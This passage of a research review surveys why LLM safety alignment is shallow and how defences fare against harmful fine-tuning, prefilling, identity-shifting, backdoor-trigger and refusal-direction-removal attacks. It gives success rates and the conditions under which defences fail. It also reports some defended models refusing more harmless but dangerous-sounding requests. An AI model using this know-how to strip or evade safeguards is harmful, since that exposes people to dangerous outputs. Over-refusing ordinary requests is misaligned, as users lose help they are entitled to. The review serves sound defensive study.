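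Ji and colleagues tested whether training a model away from its pretrained state is harder than training it back. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets, saving three checkpoints during training. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. The second direction had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. Loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so the earlier checkpoints may have written answers that were easier to learn.

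Ji and colleagues' experiment on what they call rebound is closer to harmful fine-tuning. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. A separate model scored the safety of the answers. In a parallel version with film reviews, the first stage taught positive sentiment and the second taught negative sentiment. Models with more safe or positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster after a small amount of opposite training and ended up lower than those of models with less. After the early drop, the decline slowed and levelled off.

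Ji and colleagues summarise this as deeper alignment returning faster to the pretrained distribution, where "deeper" means more alignment data, not greater token depth. They trained all their models on ordinary examples, so the experiment is a reason for caution about adding more safety training of the same kind, but it does not test training that teaches recovery from a harmful opening.

The result also fits the theory less well than it seems to. In the spring analogy, more alignment data gives a stiffer spring, which should stretch less under the same force, but the models with more alignment data changed more. A simpler explanation for the fast initial drop is that a model with more safety training gives unsafe text a lower probability, so training on that text produces larger updates. This explanation does not require any pull from the pretraining data, but it does not easily account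 for the heavily trained models ending up worse than the others.

Larger models rebounded more. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had a faster initial decline and a slower one afterwards. TinyLlama checkpoints showed the same pattern as pretraining grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. On the film reviews, the pattern also appeared when DPO replaced ordinary fine-tuning for the opposite training, and when the negative training came first. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also showed the effect on the film reviews, but a single large model cannot establish a trend. Ji and colleagues leave for future work a quantitative analysis of whether elasticity grows with size. If it does, results from the 7-billion-parameter models used in most of this research will make defences look stronger than they would be in larger systems.

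These scores don't directly show that the models moved back towards their pretrained versions, because safety scores could also fall if the models were only learning the new data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, test this more directly by measuring the distance to both the pretrained and the safety-trained model. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 harmless Dolly examples, chosen for large gradients, for near-median gradients or at random.

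| Model and selection | KL to pretrained model | KL to safety-trained model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, median gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, median gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

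The examples with large gradients moved the models closer to their pretrained versions and did more damage to safety. Elasticity would produce this result, but these examples also tended to have short answers, whereas safety-trained models usually write long ones. Training on short answers may make a model's style more like that of its pretrained version without any general pull toward that version. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients of individual examples pointed from the safety-trained parameters back toward the pretrained ones. Examples with larger gradients lined up slightly better with this direction in the final layer, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41, but there was no such relation in the middle layers. They call this evidence preliminary.

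### What the theories imply for a deeper model

The theories imply different outcomes when an attacker fine-tunes a model on harmful examples after its developer has made the later tokens of harmful answers unlikely.

If gradient concentration is right and later tokens get a weaker training signal because of their position, this limits the attacker's training as well as the developer's. Harmful fine-tuning would quickly change the model's behaviour on the opening tokens but only slowly undo safety training on later ones. Deep alignment would then be strong protection, if the developer could create it despite the weak signal. Bach and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they tested only harmless fine-tuning.

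Under autoregressive consistency, gradients are weak at tokens the model already predicts confidently. A deeply aligned model no longer confidently predicts harmful continuations, so harmful fine-tuning would produce strong gradients at these later tokens. Deeper alignment should still delay reversion somewhat, but the theory does not give the length of the delay, and the strong gradients would shorten it. Fine-tuning may also not need to change each position separately, because all positions share parameters, and an update that makes one harmful continuation more likely may do the same for many others.

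Under the elasticity account, deeper alignment offers little protection, because any realistic amount of safety training is tiny compared with the pretraining corpus, whichever tokens it changes. If the rebound results extend to token depth, deeply aligned models would start out safer but lose that safety faster, especially in larger models. This extension is a guess, since Ji and colleagues varied only the amount of training.

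Gradient concentration and autoregressive consistency both explain shallow safety training, but one measurement would distinguish them. Before any attack, a researcher could compute the gradient at each token of a set of harmful answers, in both an ordinary safety-trained model and one with deeper safety training. If gradient size depends on the model's confidence, the second model's gradients should be large well beyond the opening. If it depends on token position, they should still shrink along the answer, even though the later tokens have become unlikely.

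Testing elasticity requires separating the amount of safety training from its depth. One group of models would receive extra ordinary refusals and another would receive the same number of safety recovery examples, with several quantities tested in each group. All the models would then undergo the same harmful fine-tuning until they reached a set level of harmfulness. If the models trained on recovery examples took longer to reach it at every quantity, depth would help independently of amount. If both groups reached it sooner as the quantity grew, that would support rebound and count against adding more safety training of either kind. The comparison would need models of several sizes, since an advantage at 7 billion parameters might disappear at 70 billion.

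Even a fast fall in safety would not show that a model was returning to its pretrained state. To test that, a researcher would have to compare the attacked model with its base model on requests unrelated to the attack. If the attacked model complies with harmful requests but still answers ordinary ones like a trained assistant, it has learned something specific. Elasticity would be the better explanation if the model had also lost its assistant habits, since that would be a more general reversion.

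## Experiments that train models to recover from a harmful opening

If the later tokens of a harmful answer stay likely because safety training barely changes their probabilities, the obvious remedy is to extend safety training to those tokens. Qi and colleagues did this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on safety recovery examples, which teach a model to recover from a harmful opening. They then ran the same fine-tuning attacks on the original and retrained models.

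Ordinary safety data contain almost no examples of a model recovering from a harmful opening, and Qi and colleagues explain why. People who write refusals as training examples do not start with half a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning leaves the same gap because developers reward answers that the model itself writes. Once the model begins nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what it would do after one.

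### Refusals that start late

Qi and colleagues built and used their recovery examples in four steps.

1. They collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from a published set that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and made sure that none appeared in their tests.
2. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote a refusal to each request. A copy of the same model, whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning, wrote a harmful answer. Each request x therefore came with a harmful answer h and a refusal r.
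3. Whenever one of these triplets came up in training, the software drew a random number k. Half the time k was 0. Otherwise it was a whole number from 1 to 100, each equally likely.
4. The model received the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and its training target was the refusal.

When k is 0, this is ordinary refusal training. When k is above 0, the harmful answer breaks off, often mid-sentence, and is followed directly by a refusal such as "I cannot fulfill your request". The loss covers only the refusal, so the model learns to make a refusal likely after a harmful opening without learning to write the opening itself. This makes the harmful continuation less likely.

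Training on refusals alone could teach a model to refuse everything or make it worse at ordinary tasks. Most of the training objective therefore concerns harmless requests:

loss = 0.2 × mean[ −log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] + 0.8 × mean[ −log P(y | z) ]

Here z is an ordinary instruction from the Alpaca collection and y is the original Llama-2-7B-Chat's answer to it. The second term trains the model to keep its old behaviour on harmless requests. Each update used 16 triplets and 64 ordinary instructions, and ten passes through the triplets took 160 updates. About 1,280 of the refusals followed a harmful opening, or roughly 13 for each possible value of k.

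Meta has not published the data or procedure for Llama-2's safety training, so Qi and colleagues could only add recovery examples to the finished model. They call this "inherently sub-optimal" and would prefer to include the examples from the start.

### Protection against prefilling

The gain was large on prefilling, the test that most resembles the training. Qi and colleagues also trained versions with a lower maximum for k. The table gives the attack success rate after they supplied the first 5 to 160 tokens of a harmful answer. The last column gives each model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers to ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model.

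| Longest opening in training | 5 tokens | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 47.9% | 51.8% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 8.8% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 39.1% | 40.0% | 50.9% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 20.9% | 22.7% | 50.7% |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.5% | 14.8% | 50.1% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 49.5% |

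Models can recover from harmful openings longer than any in their training data, but less reliably as the openings get longer. After a 160-token opening, a model trained on openings of at most 25 tokens still gave less than half as many harmful answers as the original model. Training on longer openings gave more protection against the longest ones but lowered the AlpacaEval score by a point or two.

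Using harmful openings more often had a similar effect. With openings of up to 100 tokens, Qi and colleagues raised the share of training refusals that followed a harmful opening from a quarter to all. The attack success rate at 160 tokens fell from 14.8% to 5.2%, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 51.2% to 48.7%. For all further tests, they used the version with openings of up to 100 tokens in half of the examples. On five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, its scores were within 1.3 points of the original model's.

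Other attacks that leave the weights unchanged also became less effective. One appends an optimised string of text to the request to make a compliant opening likely, and its success rate on the HEx-PHI requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Another generates many answers under different sampling settings and keeps the most harmful, and its rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. Harmful requests disguised as programming tasks still worked 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%.

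The protection keeps weakening as the harmful opening grows. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested openings of up to 2,500 tokens and counted how often a stock refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, an ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on each of four benchmarks, while a version with recovery training refused between 47.0% and 61.3%. Newer models without such training can have safety alignment as shallow as Llama-2's. In the same study, a 25-token harmful opening cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

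### Fine-tuning the deepened model

None of these attacks changes the parameters, as harmful fine-tuning does. Qi and colleagues therefore repeated their fine-tuning experiments on the deepened Llama.

The experiments used the 2023 study's 100 harmful examples and two of its other attacks. Identity shifting trains the model to describe itself as completely obedient and to open its answers by agreeing. The backdoor attack trains it to comply with harmful requests that contain a secret phrase, the trigger, and to refuse the rest. The experiments also included fine-tuning on three harmless tasks. The table compares the two models after standard fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with a learning-rate warm-up.

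| Training data | Original | Deepened | Original, warm-up | Deepened, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 83.6% |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| Maths problems | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

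Harmless fine-tuning damaged the deepened model's safety much less than the original's. After training on conversation summaries, the deepened model answered 2.1% of harmful requests, against 23.4% for the original, and it learned the three tasks about as well as the original did. A warm-up gives the original model most of this benefit, and a provider of hosted fine-tuning can impose one without first retraining the model. With a warm-up, the deepened model still answered a smaller share of harmful requests in all three comparisons.

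The results for hostile data are weaker. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the deepened model gave fully harmful answers to 55.2% of the test requests, 33.7 percentage points less than the original model. The model would still comply with an attacker more often than not, and the attacker could presumably raise the rate by asking again after a refusal.

With a warm-up, the deepened model's gain over the original against identity shifting shrank from 25.6 points to 7.8, because the warm-up helped the original more. Its gain against the backdoor was only 10.9 points without a warm-up, and with one it did 3.1 points worse than the original. That reversal could be chance, because Qi and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for the deepened model, and standard deviations of one to three points were common in their main experiments. Combining the deepened model with their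 constrained fine-tuning objective did not give consistently better results.

Qi and colleagues claim "better durability against fine-tuning" in their 2024 preprint, but "slightly better durability" in the conference version. Only in the preprint do they add that, under attack with harmful data, the deepened model's rate was still lower than the original's "in multiple cases". In both versions they concede that the deepened model remains vulnerable to harmful data. "Slightly" seems too modest for harmless fine-tuning without a warm-up and about right for the attacks taken together.

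### Whether depth explains the gain

The deepened model held up better against fine-tuning on harmful examples, but its depth may not be the reason. Qi and colleagues varied the length and frequency of the harmful openings only in the prefilling tests, and they report fine-tuning results for just one deepened model. Any difference between that model and the untouched one could therefore explain the result. The case for depth would be strong if the damage from harmful fine-tuning had fallen steadily as the longest opening grew from 5 to 100 tokens, as the damage from prefilling did.

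The attack was also a fixed size, with each model receiving the same 100 examples for 25 passes. The table reports only the end state, which isn't enough to measure resistance. The original model had reached 87.9% after six updates, so if the deepened model had followed the same path a few updates late, it would have caught up well before the end. The deepening therefore probably did more than delay the attack by a few updates.

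At least two other explanations are possible. The deepened model may still have been changing slowly when training stopped, in which case more passes would have closed the gap. Or it may have learned the 100 examples thoroughly without complying as readily with new requests, in which case more passes would add little but more varied examples might add a lot. Independent tests vary these conditions. The result is some evidence against extending Ji and colleagues' rebound to token depth, since the deepened model ended up better than the original, at least at 7 billion parameters and under this one attack.

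The two models also differ in how much safety training they received. The deepened model had 160 further updates, and half of the refusals in them followed no harmful opening. Qi and colleagues do not include a control with the same 160 updates and only ordinary refusals. The lowest augmentation frequency they compare is a quarter, and their "no augmentation" row is Llama without the further updates.

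Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later ran that control for prefilling in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They trained four models on the same harmful and harmless requests, with either ordinary refusals or refusals that could follow a harmful opening of 20 to 25 tokens.

| Prefilling, attack success rate | No extra training | Ordinary refusals | Refusals after harmful openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% |
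| Llama-2-7B | 30.1% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% |

The gain against prefilling clearly comes from the harmful openings, because training on ordinary refusals made little difference in three models and made Llama-2 considerably worse. The recovery examples also did not make Llama-3 more inclined to refuse harmless requests. In one test, it wrongly refused 20.0% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 39.5% after ordinary refusal training. However, Xie and colleagues did not fine-tune these models on harmful data, so the same comparison is still missing for harmful fine-tuning.

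The attack data may also have resembled the recovery data. Qi and colleagues obtained the harmful answers in their triplets from a copy of Llama whose safety training they had removed with the methods of the 2023 study. They then attacked the deepened model with 100 examples from that study. If those or similar examples shaped the copy's answers, the deepened model had already been trained to refuse after openings in the attacker's style. An attacker with a different style of data might do better.

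### The amount and similarity of safety data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how much the quantity of safety training matters when its depth stays the same, although its main subject is similarity. Companies do not publish their safety data, so the researchers made their own safety-trained models. They taught the Llama-2-7B base model to follow instructions using 52,000 conversations, and mixed in different amounts of safety data. This data paired prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful requests, with answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then fine-tuned each model on either the same 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used or Alpaca. The table gives the harmfulness scores. The smaller sets of safety data were chosen at random.

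| Safety examples | Before fine-tuning | After 100 harmful examples | After Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 75.3% | 55.3% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 76.3% | 56.3% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 41.3% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 64.0% | 32.3% |

With 1,000 safety examples, the model was much safer at first, but the harmful examples erased the whole advantage. With 5,000 or more, some of the advantage remained. Extra ordinary safety data can therefore make a model's safety somewhat more durable, the opposite of what Ji and colleagues found in their rebound experiments. So part of the gain in the deepened Llama could come from the additional refusals alone.

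Ordinary refusal examples may well explain only a small part of the gain. In Hsiung and colleagues' models, the full set of safety data improved safety by 11 points after the harmful attack, while Qi and colleagues gained 33.7 points with 256 triplets. This suggests the recovery examples did something ordinary refusals would not have done. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies measured harmfulness differently, and Qi and colleagues added their triplets to a model that already had a company's full safety training.

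Hsiung and colleagues hypothesise that safety training breaks more easily when the later fine-tuning data resemble the safety-training data. In their account, safety training on a narrow range of text produces protection that overfits to that range, and fine-tuning on similar text then disrupts that protection.

To test this, they passed every safety example and every example of the later task through a version of the model with no safety training, and recorded the activations at the last token. They scored each safety example by its average cosine similarity to the later task's examples, which measures how closely their activations point in the same direction. Then they trained one model on the 5,000 most similar safety examples and another on the 5,000 least similar. The later tasks included Alpaca, summaries, the harmful examples, and 100 list-style questions from Alpaca. These questions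 are harmless, but training on them badly damages refusals.

| Later fine-tuning data | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Conversation summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 100 list-style questions | 74.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |

On the three harmless datasets the order was as predicted, with gaps of 2.6 to 5 points. On the harmful examples the least similar safety data did slightly worse than the others. Low similarity helped against harmful data only when Hsiung and colleagues also mixed safe examples into the later training. The scores after the harmful attack were then 46.7% with the most similar safety data and 40.7% with the least similar. Their headline reduction of up to 10.33 points matches the result for Alpaca with this defence.

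Some of these gaps may be noise. In the versions with 1,000 safety examples, the randomly chosen set scored 56.3% after Alpaca, while the most similar set scored 48.3% and the least similar 45.3%. If similarity were the main influence, the random set should have scored between the other two.

The effect, where it exists, is mainly useful to providers of hosted fine-tuning. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a provider could choose among several models with different safety training to suit the customer's data. They also advise keeping safety data private, since an attacker who has them could pick fine-tuning data to match. The developer of a published model must choose the safety data without knowing what anyone will train on later. If this hypothesis is right, any resemblance between the deepened Llama's recovery data and the attack data should have made the model less durable. The results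 on the 100 harmful examples show no effect that large in either direction.

### Harmless training can remove the ability to recover

Qi and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models only the request and scored the complete answers. A low score in that test means the model still refuses at the outset. It does not show whether the model can still recover from a harmful opening, the ability the extra training was meant to add.

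Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. At intervals during the fine-tuning, they prefilled harmful openings and measured how often the model refused to continue. With a 100-token opening, the model refused about 90% of the time before fine-tuning and about 10% of the time after 50 steps. Fine-tuning on harmful data reduced refusals even more.

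This result is compatible with Qi and colleagues' finding that harmless data barely harmed the deepened Llama, because a model can keep opening with refusals while it loses the ability to recover from a harmful opening. Differences in models and datasets may also explain some of the apparent contradiction. If the deepened Llama also lost that ability, then fine-tuning erased the training on later tokens early, and the model scored well for another reason, perhaps because the additional refusals strengthened its openings. Measuring refusals with and without a prefilled opening, on one model throughout its fine-tuning, would test this explanation.

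The finding also matters for anyone who fine-tunes a deepened model for a legitimate purpose, because the first stage of fine-tuning may remove the model's protection against prefilling, which is the clearest benefit of recovery training.

### Later ways of deepening alignment

Researchers have since proposed several other methods that extend safety beyond the opening tokens. Of the three discussed here, one was tested against harmful fine-tuning. It monitors the model as it writes and does not change the model's parameters.

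Xie and colleagues' method, DeepRefusal, combines recovery examples with changes to the activations. It uses an earlier finding that refusals depend heavily on a single direction in a model's activations. To find that direction, the researchers average the activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and subtract. If a is an activation and d is the direction, scaled to length one, then

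a′ = a − (a · d) d

removes the part of the activation that lies along d, and a model with this change mostly stops refusing. During training, DeepRefusal makes the change at random. One draw decides whether a layer takes part and another decides for each token, each with a probability of one half, so it affects about a quarter of the positions in the network. The model must learn to refuse anyway.

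On Llama-3-8B, removing the refusal direction led to harmful answers in 92.5% of cases with the released model, 77.7% after training on recovery examples alone and 0.2% after DeepRefusal. The same attack still succeeded in 36.9% of cases on Llama-2. When Xie and colleagues trained with random removal of the direction but without harmful openings, prefilling succeeded on Llama-3 83.7% of the time. So a model can learn to refuse without its usual refusal direction and still usually fail to recover from a harmful opening, while recovery examples alone give little protection against removal of the direction. Removing the direction more often during training increased refusals of harmless requests, from 20.0% with no removal to 49.5% with removal everywhere.

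A model whose refusals do not depend on a single direction might plausibly take longer to corrupt by fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues did not test this, and they state in a footnote that jailbreaking by fine-tuning is outside their paper's scope.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) obtained deeper alignment without recovery examples. They used DPO to train a model on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, ordered from easy to hard. To rate the pairs, they had a model without safety training answer each request. A pair was easy if that answer was closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training had three stages, and the pool of eligible pairs grew gradually within each stage. DPO limits how far training can move a model from a reference model, and each stage used the model from the previous stage as its reference.

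To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues computed for each token of an unsafe answer

δ(t) = log P_before(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P_after(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where "before" and "after" refer to the safety training. Unlike KL divergence, δ has a direction, since a positive value means that training made this unsafe token less likely. Averaged over three model families, its mean at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. If the logarithms are natural ones, these averages correspond to making a typical token about 27 times and about 8,100 times less likely.

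Despite this strong suppression, prefilling still produced harmful answers from the staged models in 15.3% to 29.1% of cases, compared with 34.2% to 60.0% after standard DPO. A model trained to make one harmful text extremely unlikely can still write many others. Kumar and colleagues tested five jailbreak attacks, including prefilling, none of which retrains the model. Whether values of δ like these slow an attacker's fine-tuning is an open question.

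Of the groups discussed here, only Zhang and colleagues tested their own method, Any-Depth Alignment, against harmful fine-tuning. A chat model's input contains a marker at the start of each assistant turn, and safety training teaches the model to refuse directly after it. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the marker again in the middle of a harmful answer often brings the refusal back. One version of their defence pauses at regular intervals, inserts the marker, lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a side branch and stops the answer if a refusal appears there. Another version applies a linear classifier to the activations at the inserted marker to decide whether the answer so far is harmful.

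With the classifier, the refusal rate stayed near 100% after harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens. With 100-token openings, it stayed above 99% after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the system still stopped about 90% of harmful answers on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama-2. The activations at the marker evidently still separate harmful from harmless text after a model has learned to comply with harmful requests, which fits Goel and colleagues' finding that the signal is present through much of the network.

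These numbers describe the model and the monitor together. The fine-tuned model does comply, but the classifier cuts it off. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful answers, which does not directly train the model to defeat the classifier, so an attacker who trained for that might do better. On a hosted service, the provider runs the monitor and can keep it in place however the customer's data changed the model. Someone who holds the weights can leave the monitor out, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee safety in that case.

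## Experiments that remove harmful information from internal representations

Recovery training teaches a model to refuse at more points in an answer, but it may leave intact what the model learned about harmful subjects in pretraining. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that knowledge. Their method, RepNoise, changes the model's activations on harmful text so that they contain less information an attacker could use in fine-tuning.

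The case for removing harmful information rests on findings by Jain, Wei and their colleagues, which suggest that ordinary safety training leaves harmful capabilities in place. Lee and colleagues (2024) also found that DPO bypasses the representations that produce toxic text without erasing them. If harmful capabilities do remain, fine-tuning on a few compliant examples may be enough to bring them back into use, whereas a model without them would have to learn them from the attacker's data.

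### The training objective

RepNoise is extra training that the developer runs before release. It minimises

loss = ℓ_stability + α × ℓ_noise − β × ℓ_ascent

where α and β set the weight of two of the terms.

- ℓ_stability is the usual next-token loss on harmless text, and keeps the model's acceptable behaviour. In the main experiment this text consisted of safe answers to harmful questions, mostly refusals.
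- ℓ_ascent is the next-token loss on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training pushes this loss up and makes the harmful answers less likely.
- ℓ_noise is the distance between the model's activations on harmful answers and random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

The noise term is included because a model can assign harmful answers a low output probability while its earlier layers still fully encode them. Rosati and colleagues describe this using mutual information, which measures how much information one variable carries about another. If the activations followed the same noise distribution for every text, they would contain no information about the text, and neither would any output computed from them.

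To measure the distance from noise, they use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two groups of points through the similarity of pairs. A kernel k scores a pair near 1 if the points are close together and near 0 if they are far apart. With activations a and noise samples n, the squared discrepancy is

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(n, n′) − 2 × mean k(a, n)

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group and 0.1 between them, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.0. If the average between the groups is also 0.6, the result is 0 and this measure can't distinguish them. MMD needs only samples, whereas KL divergence would require the exact distribution of harmful activations, which nobody knows.

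MMD compares the activations as a group with noise. They can look like noise overall while each one still depends on the text that produced it, much as an encrypted message looks random but keeps all its information. A low noise loss therefore doesn't prove that the harmful information is gone.

The software computes the noise and ascent terms at every layer and averages them across layers, because a penalty on the final output alone could leave earlier layers unchanged. For the ascent term, it applies the model's output stage to each layer's activations, as if the network ended there, and measures how well they predict the harmful answer. It takes the activations before the network adds them to the running total from earlier layers, because neighbouring layers look very similar after that addition. It also uses the logarithm of the ascent loss, which would otherwise grow large enough to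 dominate the other terms.

Each harmful answer is paired with a safe answer to the same question. A mask excludes the question's tokens, which appear in both texts. Without the mask, training would scramble the model's activations on the question while also requiring the model to refuse it sensibly.

Rosati and colleagues derive RepNoise's objective from a formula for the probability that training moves a model from one set of parameters to another. They argue that raising the harmful loss of the released model lowers this probability. Their simplified formula includes the factor e^(L₀ − L*), where L₀ is the harmful loss at release and L* the loss after a successful attack. As written, this factor increases with L₀, but their argument requires it to decrease. They also treat large harmful gradients as an obstacle to the attacker, whereas *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* derives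 bounds, for a simpler class of loss functions, that favour small ones. The case for RepNoise therefore rests on its experiments.

### Resistance in the original experiments

The main experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat and 10,000 pairs of harmful and safe answers to questions from BeaverTails. After one pass of RepNoise training, the researchers attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples, again in one pass, at three learning rates. They then asked it 300 new harmful questions. A classifier trained on human labels scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the table gives the averages.

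| Attack (learning rate, examples) | No defence | 10,000 extra refusals | Stability and ascent only | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
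| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

RepNoise resisted all six attacks. The version with only the stability and ascent terms, applied at the output, helped against the weakest attack but failed against the stronger ones. Ordinary refusal training did not help, and under the weakest attack it left the model more harmful than it was with no defence. This agrees with the rebound Ji and colleagues reported but not with the modest benefit Hsiung and colleagues found, so the effect of extra refusals seems to depend on the setting.

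GPT-4o-mini rated the models' harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. The strongest attack raised the undefended model's score from 1.23 to 4.27. The RepNoise model scored 1.81 after the same attack, somewhat higher than before it.

RepNoise also worked on a second task, continuing toxic text. After an attack with 351 examples, toxicity was 0.00 to 0.07 with RepNoise and 0.40 to 0.74 without it. With RepNoise, Llama-2-13b-chat and four Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters scored at most 0.12 in every attack, while their undefended copies reached 0.50 to 0.79.

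Many of the lowest scores come from models that can no longer write fluently. In a wider sweep of learning rates on the 7-billion-parameter Llama, five rates made the undefended model harmful. At two of them, the defended model scored 0.00 because its answers were no longer fluent. Rosati and colleagues say that very low scores on the other models often have the same cause. In their example, a Qwen model asked about stealing corn produced garbled sentences about corn. Losing fluency also defeats the attacker, but the scores do not show how often the defence preserved refusals rather than damaging the model.

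Stronger attacks succeeded. Training on 10,000 examples at nearly four times the highest learning rate in the table raised the score to 0.74. Two passes through the same examples at the table's highest rate also succeeded. Under the 2024 immunization framework, this counts as weak resistance.

### Harms outside the defence data

In the main table, the defender trained on the same examples as the attacker, which Rosati and colleagues call the best case for a defence. They also tested RepNoise with different examples. When they trained it on 5,000 randomly chosen BeaverTails examples and attacked with 5,000 others, the scores were 0.08 to 0.12. In another test, they left one kind of harm, such as violence or privacy violations, out of the defence data and attacked with 1,000 examples of it. Across five kinds of harm, the scores were 0.00 to 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 for the undefended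 model.

These harms still came from the same dataset, with the same style of question and the same source of answers. RepNoise did much worse when the defender and the attacker used different datasets:

| Defence data | Attack data | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Toxic text | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| BeaverTails | Toxic text | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| None | BeaverTails | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
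| Toxic text | BeaverTails | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Training on toxic text gave some protection against BeaverTails, but this protection weakened as the learning rate rose. Training on BeaverTails made the model easier to corrupt with toxic text in the weakest attack and barely helped in the others.

A smaller change in the attack data also defeated the defence. The researchers took 100 questions from HEx-PHI, which cover similar harms to BeaverTails, and generated harmful answers with a Llama model they had already attacked. After 25 passes through these examples, a model defended with BeaverTails scored 0.74, as high as the undefended models in the main table. The answers probably resembled those in BeaverTails, since the attacked Llama had learned to comply from that dataset, so the new questions alone may have been enough to defeat the defence. Further RepNoise training on the other 230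 HEx-PHI questions reduced the score to 0.01.

When the researchers attacked the BeaverTails-defended model with 100 BeaverTails examples, it scored 0.06. This suggests that the change of dataset caused the failure, but a similar 100-example attack had raised the undefended model's score only from 0.04 to 0.06, so the HEx-PHI examples may be more damaging. Either way, a defender who has not collected data close to the attacker's should expect little protection. After recovery training on only 256 requests, Qi and colleagues' deepened Llama kept some resistance to 100 harmful examples, though the two studies score harm differently.

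### Usefulness and harmless fine-tuning

RepNoise lowered the model's scores on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning by at most 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1. The defended model also learned five harmless tasks, such as turning restaurant descriptions into structured records, as well as the undefended model did.

The defence made the model less willing to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a request for the definition of a bomb. The undefended model answered 88.1% of them fully and the defended one 71.4%. Outright refusals rose from 8.0% to 11.3%, and partial refusals, in which the model answers but objects, rose from 4.0% to 17.3%. Rosati and colleagues call the increase in refusals small, but users would notice a drop of nearly 17 points in full answers.

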